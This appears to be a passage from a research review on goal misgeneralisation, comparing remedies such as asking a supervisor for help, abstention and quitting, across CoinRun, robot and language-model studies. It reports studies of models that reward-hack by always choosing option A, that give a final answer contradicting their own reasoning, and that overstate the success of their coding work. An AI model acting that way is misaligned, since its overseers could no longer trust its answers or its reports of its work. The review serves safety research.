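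Abstention would not help in CoinRun in its current form. Missing the coin scores 0, the same as abstaining, so the agent would lose nothing by never abstaining. Plaut suggests a version in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. In that version, abstaining could prevent the loss if the agent's measure of distance reflected the coin's new position, but the agent still would not collect the coin. The algorithm learns when to use the policy but never updates it, so it can limit the harm from a wrong goal without producing the right behaviour.

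This agent also has to see the reward each time it commits, which the agent in the theorem about avoiding catastrophe did not need. Plaut sees caution and asking for help as complementary, with the agent holding back until help arrives. Plaut has also worked on telling language-model agents that they may quit risky tasks.

### No direct comparison

No published experiment appears to compare asking for help with any of these other remedies in the same environment. Most studies of the other remedies compare them with ordinary training.

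Scores from different studies are not comparable, even when the game is the same. The retrained agent in *CoinRun* got the coin in 71.70% of levels, while the untreated novice in the follow-up to Trinh and colleagues' experiment apparently got it in about 80%. The two studies used different agents and may have used different levels, so this difference doesn't mean that ACE made its agent worse than an untreated one. *CoinRun* notes that its scores also differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

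A fair comparison would use the same novice and the same test levels for every remedy, and test each agent alone after the help had ended. It would also have to account for human effort, which is difficult because the remedies require different kinds. ACE needed a person to choose once between two pictures, but only after someone had provided levels with moved coins. A novice that asks for help may need thousands of answers, but nobody has to predict where the coin will be.

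| Remedy | When human information enters | What designers need beforehand | Does the policy change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for help, as tested in CoinRun | During deployment, on request | A capable supervisor and a useful signal | No |
| Moved coins | During training, through the reward | Distinguishing levels with a correct reward | Yes |
| Minimax regret training | During training, through the reward | A simulator that can produce distinguishing levels, and a correct reward | Yes |
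| Inverse reward design | Before deployment, through the written reward | A prior that includes the true reward, and a model for planning | The agent plans more cautiously but learns nothing new about the goal |
| ACE | After unrewarded exploration of new levels | Examples of the new levels | Yes |
| Language-model feedback | Late in training, through a description of the goal | New mazes to judge and some variety in the training mazes | Yes |
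| Constant supervision | At every step of deployment | A supervisor who is fast enough and always available | Only if the agent trains on the corrections |
| Abstention | Before deployment, in the choice of fallback | A safe fallback, a measure of unfamiliarity and visible rewards | No, the agent only learns when to use it |

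## How far do results from games and gridworlds carry?

Even a fair comparison of remedies in CoinRun would not show whether the results hold for a household robot or for a language model that handles someone's bank account. Some differences between the CoinRun experiments and these uses make a supervisor's help look more valuable than it would be elsewhere, and others probably make uncertainty signals look worse than they are.

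### Conditions that make help look better

The CoinRun supervisor was a program that had trained on levels like the test levels and was always available. A person called to help with an unfamiliar situation may never have seen anything like it either.

A robot experiment gives some idea of how much the supervisor's training matters. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, simulated a robot arm doing household tasks under altered conditions, with a second policy as the supervisor. The supervisor had trained on all of these alterations. With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of attempts, while the robot's own policy always failed. But when something partly hid the target object, the supervisor's success rate was 9 percentage points lower than that of the robot's own policy. A supervisor without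 this training would presumably have been even less useful.

A person could do better than the CoinRun supervisor program in one respect, by explaining that the goal is the coin. The program could only make moves, most of which fit both goals.

Help in CoinRun is also instant, because the game waits for the supervisor's move. Suppose instead that the novice takes ten steps a second, asks for help ten steps before the coin, and keeps moving while a person takes two seconds to answer. The answer then arrives when the novice is ten steps past the coin. An agent could hold back until help arrives, as Plaut proposes, but that works better for a robot making coffee than for a car in traffic.

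The largest bias probably comes from the wrong goal being harmless. In the earlier invented example, the novice would collect the coin in 80 of 100 levels and get stuck at the wall in the other 20. When it asked for help with a probability of 0.005 at each step, it got help in nearly all of those 20, because it had up to 1,000 steps to ask. Suppose instead that the novice dies on reaching the wall at step 35. It has a 16% chance of asking before then, so the supervisor rescues only about 3 of the 20 levels. The total is 83 coins with 16 handovers, the same as if the novice had handed over 16 randomly chosen levels from the start. The method's whole advantage in the earlier example therefore came from the time the novice spent safely at the wall.

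Maximum probability, the other method that did well in the follow-up, may be just as vulnerable. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, the novice using signals of this kind asked for help mostly at the wall, which would be too late if the wall were deadly.

### Conditions that make uncertainty signals look worse

Researchers chose these environments because they produce goal misgeneralisation. This is sensible for testing a remedy, but it means the experiments can't show how common wrong goals are elsewhere. The failure depends heavily on how uniform the training is, since Langosco and colleagues made it much rarer by moving the coin in just a few training levels.

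The environment also affects how well uncertainty signals work. An agent with slightly more varied training than the CoinRun novice, or one built on a pretrained network, might respond to both goals and be less sure of its move when they conflict. CoinRun may therefore be close to the worst case for these signals.

Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than anomaly detectors usually have to catch. The robot experiment gives this some support. When Keller and colleagues moved the target object by 10 cm, their best detector scored the altered scene higher than an ordinary one in about 82% of comparisons. But unlike the CoinRun novice, the robot had to locate its target to succeed during training.

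Keller and colleagues also paired the instruction for one task with a scene that lacked the objects it named. The instruction and the scene had each appeared in training but never together, so the pair is rather like a coin without a wall. Detectors that used only the camera image or only the instruction did no better than chance. Detectors that used the policy's combined processing of both scored the mismatched pair higher in at least 93% of comparisons. So an anomaly detector can catch an unfamiliar combination of familiar things, as long as the network still represents both of them.

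The 2024 study used one novice and one supervisor, so another training run might have given a different ranking, though the small number of agents does not bias the result in a known direction. YRC-Bench covered many more environments but did not test agents with wrong goals.

### What small environments make possible

The main argument for games and gridworlds is that the designers know the intended goal and can check whether the agent reached it. They can also build a level, such as one with a wall that the agent can walk through, to distinguish between two explanations of the agent's behavior.

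They can even set the degree of ambiguity, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did by varying the share of distinguishing levels in training.

It is much harder to tell which situations are new to a language model than to an agent trained in a game or gridworld because, as Plaut points out, the model's pretraining data are enormous and usually secret. A situation that never came up in the later stages of training may still have been common in pretraining.

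This control let Brown and Young test each of 298 agents on every possible pair from a set of 24 coloured shapes, such as a red cross. The agents were the 108 maze agents described earlier and 190 others trained in mazes that also contained an unrewarded object. The pairs made 276 test environments, with 100 episodes in each. The shapes included two that no agent had met in training.

The scores that Brown and Young fitted for each agent rest on the assumption that it picks object A over object B with probability

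P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))),

where s_A and s_B are the two objects' scores. The figure of about 90% for correct predictions on held-back pairs leaves out near-ties.

An agent this consistent can head purposefully for the wrong object in a new situation, so a rule that has it ask for help only when it looks confused may not trigger.

An agent may fit the formula perfectly, however, and still be unsure at each fork. For example, a score difference of 0.4 means that the agent reaches one object in about 60% of episodes and the other in 40%. Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached, but not the probability it gave each move, so their results don't show how often an uncertainty signal would have triggered a request for help.

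### Why an early goal can survive later training

Brown and Young also developed a simple model of how preferences form, which they call latent policy gradients. Each feature, such as "red" or "cross", has a value, and an object's score is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal object raises the values of its features until its score reaches a fixed level.

Suppose an agent trains first on a red cross and then on a black ring, and learning about one feature doesn't affect the others. The second stage raises the values of "black" and "ring" until the ring's score reaches the fixed level, but it doesn't lower the values of "red" and "cross". Both objects end up with the same score, so an agent offered both should choose each half the time, even though the cross stopped earning rewards after the first stage.

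The full model also lets learning about one feature change the value of another. Fitted to all the data, it predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of choices, again excluding near-ties. A version that left out everything before the last training stage reached 77.28%. A version that included all the stages but not their order reached 87.10%, so what an agent trained on seems to matter much more overall than the order in which it trained.

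Under the same simplification, the model implies that training lowers the value of an old goal only if that goal is present as an unrewarded alternative. If the agent never sees the red cross while it learns about the black ring, it still values the cross. A supervisor's answers should therefore be most useful for repair when both goals are within reach and the supervisor rejects the wrong one.

Brown and Young trained each agent only once, though the large number of related agents partly makes up for this. They also used a single type of network and a single kind of maze, so a language model could behave quite differently.

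### A language model that learned to answer A

Plaut writes that, to his knowledge, researchers have demonstrated goal misgeneralisation only in video games and have not studied it systematically in language models. The first claim is slightly too strong, because Shah and colleagues' examples include needless questions asked by Gopher, a language model. A more recent experiment deliberately gives a language model a known proxy goal.

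In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. They used reinforcement learning to train models from three families on 1,266 questions whose correct answer was always option A. Training rewarded only correct answers, but a model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

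Many of the smaller models learned to choose A. Before the biased training, Llama 3.1-8B chose A on 26% of the test questions and got 82% right. Afterward, it chose A on 94% and got 31% right, not much better than guessing. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family mostly kept solving the problems under the same reward. Ambiguous training therefore doesn't always produce the wrong goal, and we can learn little about how often it does from an environment chosen for its failures.

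The models often worked out the right answer but still chose A. For Qwen2.5-3B, a second language model judged that in 66% of responses, the reasoning supported the correct answer but the final choice was wrong. A stricter check, which compared only the last number in the reasoning with the correct one, found this in 19% of responses. In one case, the model explicitly rejected A in its reasoning and then selected it.

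This suggests that a program could compare a model's reasoning with its chosen option and call a supervisor whenever they conflict, however confident the model was in its choice. The CoinRun novice cannot provide this kind of signal. Mishra and colleagues didn't test this method, and their models never asked for help. The signal would fail if a model produced reasoning to fit the answer it was going to give.

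Mishra and colleagues did test something close to repair. They trained the biased models for another 200 steps on questions with the correct answer in random positions. Some models largely recovered on mathematics, but others kept choosing A too often. The habit persisted more on a small set of 50 questions from other subjects, such as biology and management. In two of the runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model still chose A on about 84% of these questions, compared with 24–32% for models that never had the biased training.

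The proxy could also matter outside school subjects. In a separate test, Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful action and honest work. After biased training, the model chose the harmful action in 84% of samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. This is evidence that the habit can carry over to a moral choice, but they tried only one such question, so we can't estimate how often it does.

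### Agents that may stop

There is much more evidence from larger systems about caution in general. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models as agents on 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as bank accounts, health records and smart locks. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one task, the user asked the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery without making clear which Alice Smith they meant.

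Each agent worked under three prompts. The first didn't mention stopping, the second told the agent it could quit at any time, and the third, the most detailed, listed situations in which it had to quit, such as when it could not rule out negative consequences. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, the third prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The second prompt raised safety by 0.17.

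The models behind these averages differed widely. With the detailed prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score fell slightly. Surprisingly, Claude 4 Sonnet lost almost no helpfulness while quitting so often. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway, but the scoring may also have given credit for a sensible explanation.

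Plaut, who worked on the study, notes that it cannot separate the effect of quitting from that of a prompt that stresses safety. A larger problem for the question of wrong goals is that every condition in the prompt depends on the agent noticing a risk or missing information. An agent that had learned to run to the wall would have no missing information to notice. Quitting also gives the agent no answer to learn from.

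### Agents that misjudge their own work

An agent has to notice trouble before it can ask for help, and coding agents have often been poor at this. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the probability that it was correct.

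| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models may estimate their chances of success more accurately, but lower confidence alone would not make estimates made during a task a reliable signal for when to ask for help. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, with similar drops on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. A rule that asked for help whenever the estimate dropped below 30% would have triggered in many runs that were going well. Kaddour and colleagues got somewhat better estimates by telling the reviewer to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct.

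Even when an agent's uncertainty shows that a run is likely to fail, it may not show when to step in. To examine this, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, took 1,864 runs by two language-model agents on three benchmarks. They went back to every step before the last and continued each run from there with one of four kinds of help, producing about 82,000 alternative endings. In one kind, a stronger model supplied the next action, much as the CoinRun supervisor did.

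On one of the benchmarks, a combination of uncertainty measures distinguished failed runs from successful ones fairly well, ranking the failed run as more uncertain in up to 73% of comparisons. But no single measure reliably identified the step where help would do the most good. The best measure's rank correlation with the actual benefit was typically only 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. Help at a random step also made successful runs worse on average. The same difficulty arose in CoinRun, where the novice asked for help at the wall and not at the coin, but here the agents had no known wrong goal.

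Li and colleagues then trained a program to predict the benefit of help, using all the measures together. It raised scores in all 12 test settings, by an average of 7.8 points. Like the skylines in CoinRun, it had to be trained on cases where the effect of helping was already known.

### Handing over to a stronger system

Asking for help when uncertain can also clearly beat asking at random. In *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026), small models carried out tasks on a computer and handed over to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, when they seemed likely to fail. This scored 6.55 to 11.94 points higher than handing over at random at the same rate. The best combination completed 73.66% of tasks and cost 19.2% less than Claude Opus 5 alone, which completed 72.90%.

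The signal in that study came from comparing the small model's internal state with states from its own past successes and failures. This method is hard to apply when an agent has learned the wrong goal. In CoinRun's training levels, running to the wall always counted as a success, so the recorded failures would include falls and collisions with monsters but no runs in which the agent went past the coin. A designer would first need failures from levels where reaching the wall doesn't also mean getting the coin.

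Results with robots have been weaker when the task stays the same. Keller and colleagues scored each method of choosing which cases to refer from 0 (random choice) to 1 (perfect hindsight). Across ten standard tasks, their two detectors scored about 0.5, but counting how many demonstrations of each task the robot had seen scored 0.52. The detectors had mostly separated new tasks from familiar ones. Within a single task, the best score was 0.11. It rose to 0.46 when the researchers altered the camera images and instructions in ways that the supervisor had trained to handle.

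They also found that unfamiliar conditions were not always harmful. Mild image noise raised some detectors' scores but did not make the robot fail more often. A detector like this would sometimes trigger a call for human help when the robot didn't need it.

*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) used a physical robot arm in a toy kitchen. An expert marked the steps at which the robot was making no progress, and a small network learned to predict those marks from the robot's uncertainty. The network called for help on 47% of steps in failed attempts and 5% in successful ones, compared with 12% and 3% for a simple entropy threshold. This suggests that patterns of uncertainty over time carry more information than a single number. But the robot failed because it could not do the task, not because it was skilfully doing a different one.

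The experiments on quitting, overconfidence and handovers all test whether agents recognise risks or the limits of their skill. None of them starts with an agent that has a known proxy goal. The experiment by Mishra and colleagues starts with such an agent, but it includes no requests for help.

### An experiment that would separate exposure, correction and repair

A better test could use CoinRun's usual training, in which the coin is always beside the wall. In the test levels, the coin would be elsewhere, and touching the wall before collecting the coin would kill the agent, as in Plaut's proposed variant. Late requests for help would then no longer count as successes.

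The experiment would need many novices from separate training runs. By a standard rule of thumb, the number needed in each group is about

n = 16 × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the typical variation between runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If the share of coins collected varies by 5 percentage points from run to run, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 novices per group, and detecting 3 points takes about 44. The researchers should include every novice they train, even those that happen to learn the right goal. Otherwise the results would describe only the worst cases.

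One group of novices would ask for help when an uncertainty signal crossed its threshold, another at random, and a third on a timer. People would answer, and every novice would receive the same number of answers. The game would keep running while people thought, so the experiment would include their delays as well as their mistakes. With 16 novices per group, 500 answers per novice and five seconds per answer, the three groups would need about 33 hours of human time. A program could replace the human supervisors for part of each group's test, to show how much human errors and delays mattered.

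Each novice would exist in two copies. One would receive help without learning, as in the existing studies, and the other would train on the answers. The researchers could then measure the three effects separately:

| Effect | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Whether observers can name an agent's goal from its requests and the answers | Requests from agents that learned the right goal |
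| Correction | Coins and deaths while help is available | Help at random moments and help on a timer |
| Repair | Coins and deaths on new levels after help has ended | The same novice before help, and novices that trained on answers to random requests |

If the novices did better alone after training on the answers, but equally so in every group, the uncertainty signal would have added nothing.

The final test needs several kinds of level, including some with other yellow objects in case the novice has learned to fetch anything yellow. The deadly wall already rules out the possibility that the novice has merely learned to turn back at the wall, because such a novice would die there. The researchers should also train the novice further on ordinary levels and then repeat the test, because the old goal might regain its influence.

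The same design would work for a language model. Researchers could use the method of Mishra and colleagues to train a model that prefers option A, then let it ask a person for the answer to some of the questions. The answer would fit both the intended goal and the proxy of choosing A when A is correct, but only the intended goal in the other three quarters of cases. After training on these answers, the model would answer new questions without help. The new questions should cover more than mathematics, since some of the retrained models did much better on mathematics than on other subjects.
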